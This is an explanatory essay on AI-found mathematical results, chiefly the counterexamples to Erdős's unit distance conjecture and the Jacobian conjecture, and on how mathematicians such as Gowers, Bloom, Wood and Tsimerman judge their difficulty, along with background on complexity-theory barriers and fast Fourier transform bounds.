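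The result is Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled. Each step needs only calculus and patience, but van den Essen already knew the answer. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out to him that Alpöge's third output factors, and van den Essen writes that he had at first assumed it was too much to hope that *x* + *x*²*y* could be part of a counterexample. His reconstruction shows that the map has a short derivation, but it is poor evidence that the derivation was easy to find, since specialists had missed it for 87 years.

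How Claude found the map is not known. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew, also a mathematician, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work leading to the map. Neither the conversation nor the model's reasoning was public when people began to speculate. j2kun, a commenter on a discussion site, passed on a suggestion that Claude started from a 1999 example by Anatoli Vitushkin that used fractions of polynomials. If so, Claude's wide knowledge would explain the result, but nobody has confirmed this. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit describes giving one copy of Claude the answer and asking it to write hints for another, which then found the map. The hints included the number of points to merge and the kind of functions to combine, so the experiment mainly shows how much a few good hints narrow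 the search.

### Eight ways to look for an example

In his August 2026 post, Gowers lists eight general methods for finding an example and asks which of them suit a system that knows a lot and can make very many attempts.

| Method | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Test the standard examples one after another. | Volume |
| Standard constructions | Combine basic examples, for instance by taking products or limits. | Gowers does not say |
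| Metavariables | Leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and let each difficulty narrow down what it must be. | Judgement |
| Try to prove the opposite | Find the intermediate statement that such a proof would need, and look for an object that violates it. | Judgement |
| Successive approximation | Guess, work out why the guess fails, and repair it. | Judgement |
| Just do it | Build the object in stages, with each stage securing one more of infinitely many easy requirements. | Volume |
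| Random choice | Show that an object chosen at random probably works. | Volume |
| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail form a negligibly small set. | Volume |

Gluskin constructed his normed spaces by random choice. Van den Essen's reconstruction is a good example of using metavariables, since he left *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* open until he could work out their values from the determinant. If Claude reached the map in a similar way, it used one of the methods that Gowers thinks need judgement.

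Gowers describes judgement as a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere, which he calls a "nose". Judgement matters because search trees grow quickly. If each of 20 steps in an argument offers ten options, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A machine a million times faster than a person can search only six steps further in the same time. A person who can dismiss eight of the ten options at each step has about a million paths left. Gowers therefore expects humans to keep an advantage longest on problems whose search trees are deep and branch heavily, where even a computer has to prune.

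His evidence that models lacked this sense in August came partly from his own experience. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also reported reducing a question to a narrower one, which is encouraging at first but less so after five such reductions without any progress. He also noticed that experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint.

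Gowers gives two reasons why models might not learn to recognise promising approaches just by getting bigger. They learn mostly from finished proofs, which leave out the dead ends, and a system fast enough to explore the dead ends gains little by learning to avoid them. He suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many.

He does not consider this evidence scientific. He thinks a nose might emerge within a year or two, and points out that human mathematicians also learn little about how to do research from published papers. He sees no easy way to test the idea, because an argument that looks like deep thought may follow a model in the literature. Someone could give a carefully designed set of problems to weaker AI systems that have been shielded from much of that literature, and see which kinds they solve.

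The objection to his account is that the written reasoning behind some AI results looks selective. In the unit distance problem, for example, OpenAI's model does not appear to have worked through every option. A reader can see which approaches the model dropped, but cannot tell whether it dropped them from a sense of whether they were making progress or from memory of how similar attempts had ended. Experts' remarks about small hints are also ambiguous. A hint helps by narrowing the search, so a model that needed no hint either had some way of choosing among approaches or tried a great many of them.

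Gowers says he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points a high-dimensional grid can contain with no three in a line. That proof improved on the old bounds by a wide margin, using a method quite unlike anything he had thought of trying. In late November 2026 it was too early to say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was as surprising.

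### What a charge of brute force can take away

A charge of brute force concerns how someone found a result, so it has no bearing on whether the result is true. Alpöge's map would refute the Jacobian conjecture even if he had chosen its coefficients at random. The charge doesn't make the map less useful either. The day after the announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of further counterexamples, and Gao later constructed new ones in four and five dimensions. Both worked from the map's structure, which doesn't depend on how Claude found it.

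Calling a result brute force can reduce the credit it gets for insight. It can also reduce the hope that the method will work elsewhere, since a search that succeeds on one problem may be useless on another where wrong guesses are hard to recognise or do not eliminate many others. The two-colour problem about Pythagorean triples has an obvious three-colour version, but the 200-terabyte proof contains no idea that would make that version easier to solve.

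To show that a result came from brute force, a critic needs to know how many attempts the system made and how it chose them. For the Boolean Pythagorean triples, the researchers published both. For the Jacobian conjecture, the number of equations makes a blind search implausible, but van den Essen wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. Without a record of the attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude judged well where to look or drew on an older construction that nearly worked.

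## How hard a problem was: the unit distance case

People usually judge how hard a problem was after seeing the solution, when each step looks natural. The unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, is a good case for examining these judgements. The nine mathematicians who wrote the shorter version of the proof also recorded their separate verdicts on it. One of the nine, Gowers, proposed a way to measure difficulty.

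### The question and Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*, according to OpenAI (2026).

Erdős found more unit-distance pairs in the grid by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. In a grid with spacing 1, a point far enough from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1. It has 8 at distance √5, which is one step in one direction and two in the other. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². At distance √1105 it has 32.

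The pattern comes from prime factors. The number 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the grid must be wider than the chosen distance, so each new prime also multiplies the number of points needed by roughly the prime itself. Going from 65 to 1105 takes 17 times as many points. The next doubling takes 29 times as many and the one after it 37 times, and the multiplier keeps growing because each doubling needs a larger prime than the last.

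Erdős's grid therefore gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a fixed number. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks to 0 as *n* grows, but very slowly. Even when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰, log log *n* is only about 5.4.

Erdős also proved that the number of pairs is at most of the order of *n*^(3/2). His proof uses the fact that two circles cross at no more than two points, so two points can have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to *n*^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has lowered the exponent since. Tao gives one reason for this in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). If neighbours are defined with a parabola instead of a circle, the exponent 4/3 is correct, so a better bound has to use some property that circles have and parabolas lack.

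Almost everyone expected the true exponent to be 1. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. Noga Alon of Princeton University, one of the nine, thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem, yet nobody had found a better arrangement than the grid. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, mentions a newer reason for the belief, a 2025 proof by Alon and two colleagues that for typical ways of measuring distance in the plane, the number of pairs is never much more than *n* log *n*.

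### From grid points to larger number systems

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many *n* for which *n* points can have at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances. Erdős had thought that δ could not stay fixed as *n* grows. The construction starts from his grid.

Each grid point corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, and multiplying two such numbers multiplies their lengths. The prime 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), a pair of mirror images of length √5, and 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one number from each pair gives a number of length √65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of neighbours, because it adds a choice between two mirror images.

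Adding √3 to the system makes a typical number *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3. Each number is specified by four whole numbers, so the system has degree 4. In this larger system, 13 breaks into four factors instead of two. These form two mirror-image pairs, so one prime now gives two free choices. In a system of degree *D*, a suitable prime gives *D*/2 free choices.

These numbers don't form a grid in the plane because some of them are too close together. The number 2 − √3 is about 0.27, its square is about 0.07, and its higher powers come as close to 0 as one likes. The solution is to plot each number in several planes at once. Since √3 and −√3 both have the square 3, a second plane can use −√3 in place of √3. There 2 − √3 becomes 2 + √3, or about 3.73. A number that is very small in one plane is large in another, so the points stay apart when all the planes are taken together, and they form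 a grid in *D* dimensions.

The construction takes all the numbers in a window that limits their size in every plane, then keeps only their positions in the first plane. No two numbers share a position there, so no points are lost. The construction uses number systems in which mirror images in one plane are mirror images in all of them. The products of chosen factors then have the same length in every plane, so adding one of these products to a point never moves it far in any plane. As the degree of the number system grows, a smaller share of points stays inside the window after such a move, but the number of products grows faster than that share shrinks.

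In Tao's rough count, *t* primes of size about *T* in a system of degree *D* give about *T*^(*Dt*/2) points, each with about 2^(*Dt*/2) neighbours. Doubling the neighbours therefore requires *T* times as many points, whatever the degree, so *n* points have about *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ = log 2 / log *T*. Erdős kept the degree fixed, so he needed more and more primes to make *n* large. This made *T* grow and δ fall towards 0. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so *T* and δ stayed the same. With primes near 100, δ would be about 0.15 if there were no losses elsewhere in the argument.

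Some of the gain is lost at the edges of the window. Some is also lost because numbers in larger systems often have more than one factorisation into primes, and some combinations of factors then don't correspond to any number in the system. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it would cancel the gain if it grew too quickly with the degree. The proof therefore needs an endless sequence of ever larger systems in which the class number grows no faster than a fixed number raised to the power of the degree, while the chosen primes still break up fully. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build towers of number systems that keep the class number under control, and later number theorists had shown how to control the primes as well.

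In the shorter version of the proof, Alon and colleagues use a single prime, 101, and a tower that starts from square roots involving 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. They call the model's choice to use many primes once each unnecessarily subtle in retrospect.

### What the exponents amount to

Any positive δ is enough to prove the theorem, and the first explicit value, from Alon and colleagues, was tiny, giving an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Their argument raises the factors of 101 to a power high enough for the gain to exceed the loss. They used roughly the smallest power that works, about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, so the gain barely exceeds the loss.

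Sawin (2026) sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, using 22 primes between 2 and 179, with powers of 50 or less, to obtain an exponent of 1.014114. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, he puts the gain at roughly one per cent more pairs with each doubling of the number of points.

Ignoring constant factors, with an exponent of 1+δ, *n* must reach 2^(1/δ) before *n*^(1+δ) is twice as large as *n*.

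| Exponent | Where it comes from | Points needed to double the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | Alon and colleagues | a number with about 4.8 × 10³⁶ digits |
| 1.014114 | Sawin | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| 1.03583 | online contributors, late May 2026 | about 250 million |
| 1.333... | the 1984 upper bound | 8 |

Even Sawin's version gives fewer unit distances than Erdős's grid at any size that anyone could draw. With 2 × 10²¹ points, the grid can use the twelve suitable primes from 5 to 101. Most points then have 16,384 neighbours, and the whole set has about 7,000 pairs per point, compared with two from Sawin's formula. Erdős's extra exponent is about log 2 / log log *n*, so it falls below Sawin's 0.014 only when *n* has about 10²¹ digits. For it to fall below the exponent of Alon and colleagues, the number of digits in *n* would itself need to have more than 10³⁶ digits.

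Drawing the new sets of points would not be useful, and the size of the exponent is a poor measure of the result. Erdős asked whether the extra exponent has to shrink to 0 as the number of points grows. An extra exponent that stays at 10⁻³⁸ is enough to prove that it does not. Sawin increased the exponent by a factor of about 10³⁵, which did not change the answer.

The large improvements also came quickly, with a series of posts from 21 to 25 May raising the exponent from 1.014 to 1.03583, according to the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent*. Several contributors worked with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the table marks their figures as unverified, though Tao gave 0.03583 as the known lower limit for δ in July. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) uses a program to optimise the remaining choice of primes and powers. Sawin also proved that this type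 of argument can't raise the exponent above about 1.243, so it can't close the gap to 4/3.

Thomas Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and for this one his answer was a "moderated yes". Number theory is more useful for such geometric questions than he and others had suspected, but the proof contains no new geometric tool of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin found serious obstacles to using the same idea on two related problems, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the question of how few different distances *n* points can have.

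### Nine verdicts

OpenAI asked for the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. All nine mathematicians accepted the proof and none called it trivial, but they differed over what had kept people from finding it.

Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement and its use of number theory elegant and clever. He wrote that many excellent researchers had tried to solve the problem and failed. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who had not heard of the problem before, found the proof very "human" and extremely ingenious, and concluded that AI models can have original ideas and carry them through. He had read the model's written reasoning, most of which was about building a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

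Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. It was the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself. He compared it with a few well-known problems that were solved by short, clever arguments, and suggested that such cases arise because specialists have settled on a wrong belief or because the solution needs ideas from an area that few of them know. Victor Wang pointed out that sequences of objects of growing degree had been decisive in other parts of mathematics. He also noted that the whole argument can be written in a few pages for a reader who has taken a first graduate course in algebraic number theory.

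When Gowers first heard of the result, in a video call, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting to the idea that mathematicians might soon have nothing left to do. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, and was relieved. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, though he did not claim that this had happened. (The section on proofs and examples covers the arguments for and against this view of counterexamples.) Even so, he wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

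Bloom's surprise also lessened when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of the grid. He explains the 80-year wait by the number of unlikely things that had to happen together. A good mathematician had to:

- spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
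- think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems, and put in the time;
- know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that supplies the towers, to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

If, for illustration, one good mathematician in ten meets the first condition, and one in ten of those who meet each condition also meets the next, then one in 10,000 meets all four. On this account, the problem could stay open for decades even though no single step was beyond the experts. Bloom wrote that the AI met every condition because it combines great patience with knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

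Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal that July, provides a test of this account. He had briefly tried and failed to disprove the conjecture with number systems other than Erdős's, so he had satisfied at least the second and third items on Bloom's list. He varied the systems, but their degree was bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it "very scary", because one loses any intuition for how the sizes involved compare. This approach requires deciding how large to make the primes and the window, whether to use large products, and how fully the primes should break up, and these choices affect each other. Bloom's list leaves out this difficulty of carrying the idea through.

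Sawin explained why someone in Tsimerman's position would have had little encouragement. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one larger number system and let the window grow. In Tao's rough count, the degree then cancels out and the primes grow just as they do in Erdős's grid. Sawin's calculation, using the standard theorem on how primes thin out, gives Erdős's bound again for every fixed system, so it gives no reason to think larger systems are better or to try a sequence of them. The gain appears only if the degree goes to infinity while the primes stay small.

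Tsimerman agreed that nothing in the finished proof is very surprising. But he called the construction intimidating even for someone who knows what is going on, and warned that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact". People who know how something turned out overestimate how easily they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The effect is strong in mathematics because a written proof contains only the choices that worked.

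### Gowers's measure: hint length

One way to define difficulty more precisely is to ask how much help an expert would need. Gowers's group at Cambridge, which works on automatic theorem proving, has discussed a measure he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Gowers's version measures a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it.

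Hints have a length in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Imagine a book that lists useful hints by number, with short numbers for common ones. A hint of *k* bits picks out one of 2^*k* entries. But an expert can always do without the hint by trying all 2^*k* entries in turn, so a long hint is worth much more than a short one. Gowers therefore suggests a cost of roughly

2^*k* + *t*

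where *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hint in hand. More hints raise the first term and lower the second, and the difficulty of the proof is the smallest total that any set of hints can achieve.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers sketches a sequence of hints, like the parts of a question on an exercise sheet. The first is "look for a counterexample". The second is to generalise Erdős's grid, and the expert can get from there to other number systems without further help. Gowers doesn't know this part of number theory well, so he asked Sawin for the next hint. Sawin suggested trying number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thought this would help a great deal but probably wouldn't turn the rest of the proof into an exercise.

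Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Both terms are in hours, on the assumption that an expert could dismiss a useless hint in one hour.

| Hints given so far | Bits added | *k* | 2^*k* | *t* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,001 |
| look for a counterexample | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,016 |
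| generalise Erdős's grid | 4 | 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 500,256 |
| let the degree grow, keep the primes small | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | 500 | 66,036 |
| use a Golod–Shafarevich tower | 4 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,616 |

These figures give a difficulty of 66,036. Naming the tower as well would save the expert 460 hours, but the extra hint would add more to the difficulty than those hours take off, because an expert at that point could look the tower up. Gowers similarly remarks that many of the ideas in the actual proof were already in the literature, and that an expert needs either no hint to find them or only a general hint to search for them.

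He had the impression that the total length is fairly short for the unit distance problem. He guessed that the solution of the distinct distances problem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI, would have needed a longer sequence because it combined several surprising ideas. He called this guess wild speculation. If it is right, it would justify his relief, but he did not expect the relief to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected.

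### Where the measure goes wrong

Gowers names some defects himself. In a book of hints, "look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" would be the two shortest entries, at one bit each. But he had thought a little about the unit distance problem and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it, so the one-bit hint to look for a counterexample would have changed his view of the problem considerably. The usual fix is to count more surprising hints as more bits. If an expert gives the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, the news that it is false counts as four bits, since 16 is 2⁴, so the table uses four. Some short hints are more surprising still, because they point to an idea from a distant area that has, as Gowers puts it, "no right to work".

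The sum 2^*k* + *t* also leaves out the work of trying hints one after another. An expert without help doesn't know that "generalise Erdős's grid" is a promising hint until they have followed it for a while, and they may have to follow many others just as far.

The choice of expert matters even more. An algebraic number theorist already knows the Golod–Shafarevich towers, while a specialist in discrete geometry may never have heard of them and would need a long hint or a textbook. But the geometer knows Erdős's grid well, whereas Shankar, Litt and Melanie Matchett Wood knew little or nothing about the problem. An "expert" here means a person or team with both kinds of knowledge.

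Hindsight affects the hints themselves. Only someone who has seen the proof can write the sequence of hints, and that person naturally describes the decisive step as briefly as possible. The short hint "Let the degree grow, keep the primes small" excludes all the other arrangements of degree, primes and window that Tsimerman lists. If it should count as 16 bits instead of 8, the total in that row of the table would rise from about 66,000 to about 17 million, so a small disagreement about how surprising a hint is can change the verdict from "easy" to "very hard".

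OpenAI gave the model no hints, according to EPRI (2026), an energy research institute that tracks AI progress. The prompt stated the problem precisely and demanded a complete solution. The run took about 32 hours of computing and cost about $1,000. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so that figure excludes the cost of finding out which problem it could solve.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a cleaned-up summary of the original record, but it includes many failed attempts. The model considered separate copies of a known arrangement, which dilute the gain. It tried the corners of a many-dimensional cube, flattened into the plane, which give only about *n* log *n* unit-distance pairs. It also tried the corners of regular polygons and repeated turns by the angle of a 3-4-5 triangle, but neither beat the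 grid. It tried the standard methods for proving the conjecture and found each too weak. Then it noted that the points of any best possible arrangement can be algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree, and that this degree might be a source of counterexamples.

That last remark gives the same information as Gowers's second hint and part of Sawin's. The summary does not show why the model took it up then, and a system without hints could have reached it by judgement or persistence, as the section on search explains. Either way, the model used part of *t* to find these hints itself.

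### Wood's counterfactual

Wood makes the strongest claim that the problem was within human reach. She believes that if someone had assembled the expertise of the nine a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in the time they later spent reading and thinking about the AI proof. She adds that nobody would have had a particular reason to look for a counterexample, assemble that group, or persuade its members to work on this problem.

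In Gowers's terms, Wood's imaginary team gets two hints. They are told to look for a counterexample, and the choice of mostly number theorists for the team indicates where to look. Her claim is therefore compatible with a substantial hint length, because it covers only the work that remains once somebody has asked the right people the right question.

The best evidence for her view is how quickly the same people went further once they had the idea. Sawin's explicit exponent appeared within days. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) then disproved another long-standing conjecture of Erdős for the real numbers, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The conjecture was that, for any set of *N* numbers, either the number of different sums of pairs or the number of different products of pairs must be nearly *N*². The set 1, 2, 3, ..., *N*, for example, has few sums but many products,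 and the reverse is true of the powers of 2. Bloom and colleagues built sets, again from number systems whose degree grows, in which both counts are at most *N*^(2−*c*) for a fixed *c* > 0. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, as Quanta Magazine noted in August.

This shows that the experts could use the idea very well, but not that they could have found it. All of them began after learning from the AI proof that the conjecture was false and that growing the degree was the way to refute it. Tsimerman's attempt is the only one among the nine made without that knowledge, and it failed, though he worked alone and only briefly. One failure and a confident guess are little evidence for deciding the question. Nobody can now run Wood's experiment on this problem, because every suitable expert knows the answer. Someone could run it on the next one by telling a team to look for a counterexample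 before the AI proof becomes public.

Wood was also concerned that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems had produced incorrect proofs.

### An easier route that nobody had taken

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees reported that their model Claude Mythos could also disprove the conjecture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a set-up in which isolated copies of the model work on the problem, and one copy then summarises their approaches as hints for fresh copies. The people running it already knew that an AI could solve the problem, so this is weaker evidence of the model's ability than a first solution would be.

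Mythos often took a different route, and one of its arguments needs much less number theory. It replaces the towers with explicit number systems, made by adjoining the square roots of many ordinary primes, and lets the number of primes and the degree grow together. Tao calculates that this gives *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) pairs. This is more than Erdős's grid gives, and it refutes the sharper form of the conjecture he stated in 1946, which allowed only *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some fixed *C*. The extra exponent still shrinks to 0, so the argument does not refute the weaker and better-known form, *n*^(1+o(1)). Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, lists a machine-checked version of Alpöge's one-page elementary disproof of the 1946 form.

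Tao can easily imagine a history in which people or an AI first found the construction with square roots, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and somebody later improved it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. The resulting theorem would have been the same one that OpenAI's model proved, but an expert who already knew the earlier construction might have needed only one more hint to reach it.

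## What it means to get past a fundamental obstacle

A problem may stay open because nobody has combined the right ideas, as happened with the unit distance conjecture. It may also stay open because there is a reason why the ideas people have cannot work. Commentators then praise a solution for getting past a "fundamental obstacle", a phrase that covers three different things:

- a barrier, which rules out a whole class of methods;
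- a heuristic obstacle, which is a good informal reason why the known methods fail;
- a shared belief that something is impossible, which may rest only on the failure of everyone who has tried.

### Barriers in complexity theory

The best-known barriers concern P versus NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group.

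Proving that P ≠ NP requires showing that NP contains a problem no fast program can solve. Diagonalization, which Alan Turing used in 1936, is a way to construct a problem that every program on a list fails to solve. The problem is defined so that the first program gets the first input wrong, the second gets the second input wrong, and so on.

Most diagonalization proofs run other programs and use only their output, so they relativize, meaning they still work if every program can consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed type of question in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay built one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. With the first, programs can find answers as easily as they check them. The second holds secret passwords. A program can check a password by consulting the oracle once, but it may have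 to try every possible password to find one that works. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also hold with the first oracle, where the statement is false. So any successful proof has to use some feature of real computation that disappears when programs get an oracle.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, called natural proofs, in 1994. It applies to proofs that a function needs a large circuit, or network of AND, OR and NOT operations. To prove this, researchers usually looked for a property that the function has and no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich noticed that in nearly all the known proofs, most randomly chosen functions also had the property, and a computer with the function's full table of values could test for it quickly. Such a property would give a fast test that tells the output of small circuits from randomness. Modern cryptography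 depends on small circuits for which no such test exists. If those circuits exist, as most experts believe, no proof of this type can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits.

Neither barrier implies that P ≠ NP is unprovable, and researchers have got past relativization before. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that a weak checker can verify the answer to any problem solvable with limited memory by questioning a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already built an oracle for which the corresponding statement is false. Shamir's proof got past relativization because it rewrote logical formulas as polynomials, which does not work for an arbitrary oracle. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved a further barrier, algebrization, which also applies to proofs that use this technique.

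### Why energy does not tame a fluid

To prove that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations stays smooth for ever, mathematicians look for a quantity that stays limited and stops the flow from concentrating at a point. The natural candidate is the total energy, but it gives too little control at small scales. For example, the shrinking vortex in OpenAI's proof with an external force needs less and less energy as it becomes narrower and faster, so a limit on total energy cannot rule out ever smaller and faster whirls. Mathematicians call the equations supercritical for this reason.

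This obstacle is heuristic, since someone might still combine the energy with some other feature of the equations. Tao turned part of it into a theorem in 2014. He altered the equations by averaging the term that describes how the fluid carries itself along, kept the law of energy intact, and constructed a solution that blows up. A proof of smoothness must therefore use a property of the real equations that his altered ones lack.

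Supercriticality is an obstacle to proving smoothness but not to proving blow-up. OpenAI's proof used supercriticality to show blow-up, which settled the official problem without getting past the obstacle the problem was famous for.

### The Fourier transform and other wrong beliefs

The Fourier transform takes *n* measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how strongly each of *n* frequencies is present. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the obvious method takes about *n*² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a faster method, the fast Fourier transform. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about *n* further steps. Repeating the split until single measurements remain takes log₂ *n* rounds, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n* steps. For a million measurements,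 that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

For sixty years most experts believed that *n* log *n* was the best possible, although nobody had proved it. Jacques Morgenstern came closest in 1973, with a theorem about algorithms in which each step adds multiples of two earlier results and no multiplier is larger than 1. Each step can at most double a certain volume, and the whole transform multiplies that volume by *n*^(*n*/2), so the algorithm needs at least (*n*/2) log₂ *n* steps. The theorem does not apply if the multipliers can be arbitrarily large.

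In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. On 24 November it settled how many steps the transform needs when each step can add any multiples of two earlier results. According to a December article by Maier, the minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a million measurements, that is about 4.5 million steps, ignoring constant factors. By Morgenstern's theorem, the new algorithms must use multipliers that grow with *n*. Large multipliers can magnify rounding errors, so a transform with fewer steps may not run faster on a phone.

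Other shared beliefs proved false in the same months. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, covers the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially. 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Although experts had been too pessimistic about the Fourier transform, many had been too optimistic about multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers, which they hoped would take little more than *n*² steps. Computational Complexity (2026) reports a proof that it takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. According to Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, the exact exponent is 9/4.

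Disproving a widely shared belief can be important, but by itself it is weak evidence of a new method. The belief may have lasted because few people seriously tried to disprove it, as with the unit distance conjecture.

### The determinant and the permanent

Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. It is a good test of claims about overcoming obstacles, because complexity theorists had thought hard about why such theorems are difficult to prove.

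For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent uses a plus sign instead, giving 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a larger table, both use every possible product of one entry from each row, all in different columns. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the 3 by 3 table of the numbers 1 to 9, which has determinant 0 and permanent 450. A 20 by 20 table has about 2.4 billion billion products.

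The determinant can be computed quickly because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. One can therefore clear every entry below the diagonal and multiply the entries on the diagonal, which takes a few thousand steps for a 20 by 20 table. In the small table, subtracting 3 times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and 1 × (−2) is −2, as before. This method doesn't work for the permanent, because subtracting rows can change it. The permanent of the original table is 10, but that of the new table is −2.

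In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent, even for tables of 0s and 1s, is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means the worker can do the job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant suggested a simpler setting for comparing the two calculations, the algebraic circuit, which starts from the entries of the table and fixed numbers and can only add and multiply, reusing earlier results any number of times.

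Roughly, VP contains the formulas that such circuits can compute in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of *n*, including the determinant. A formula in VNP is a sum of exponentially many values of a VP formula, one for each way of setting its extra variables to 0 or 1. Valiant proved that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so the two classes are equal exactly when the permanent has small circuits.

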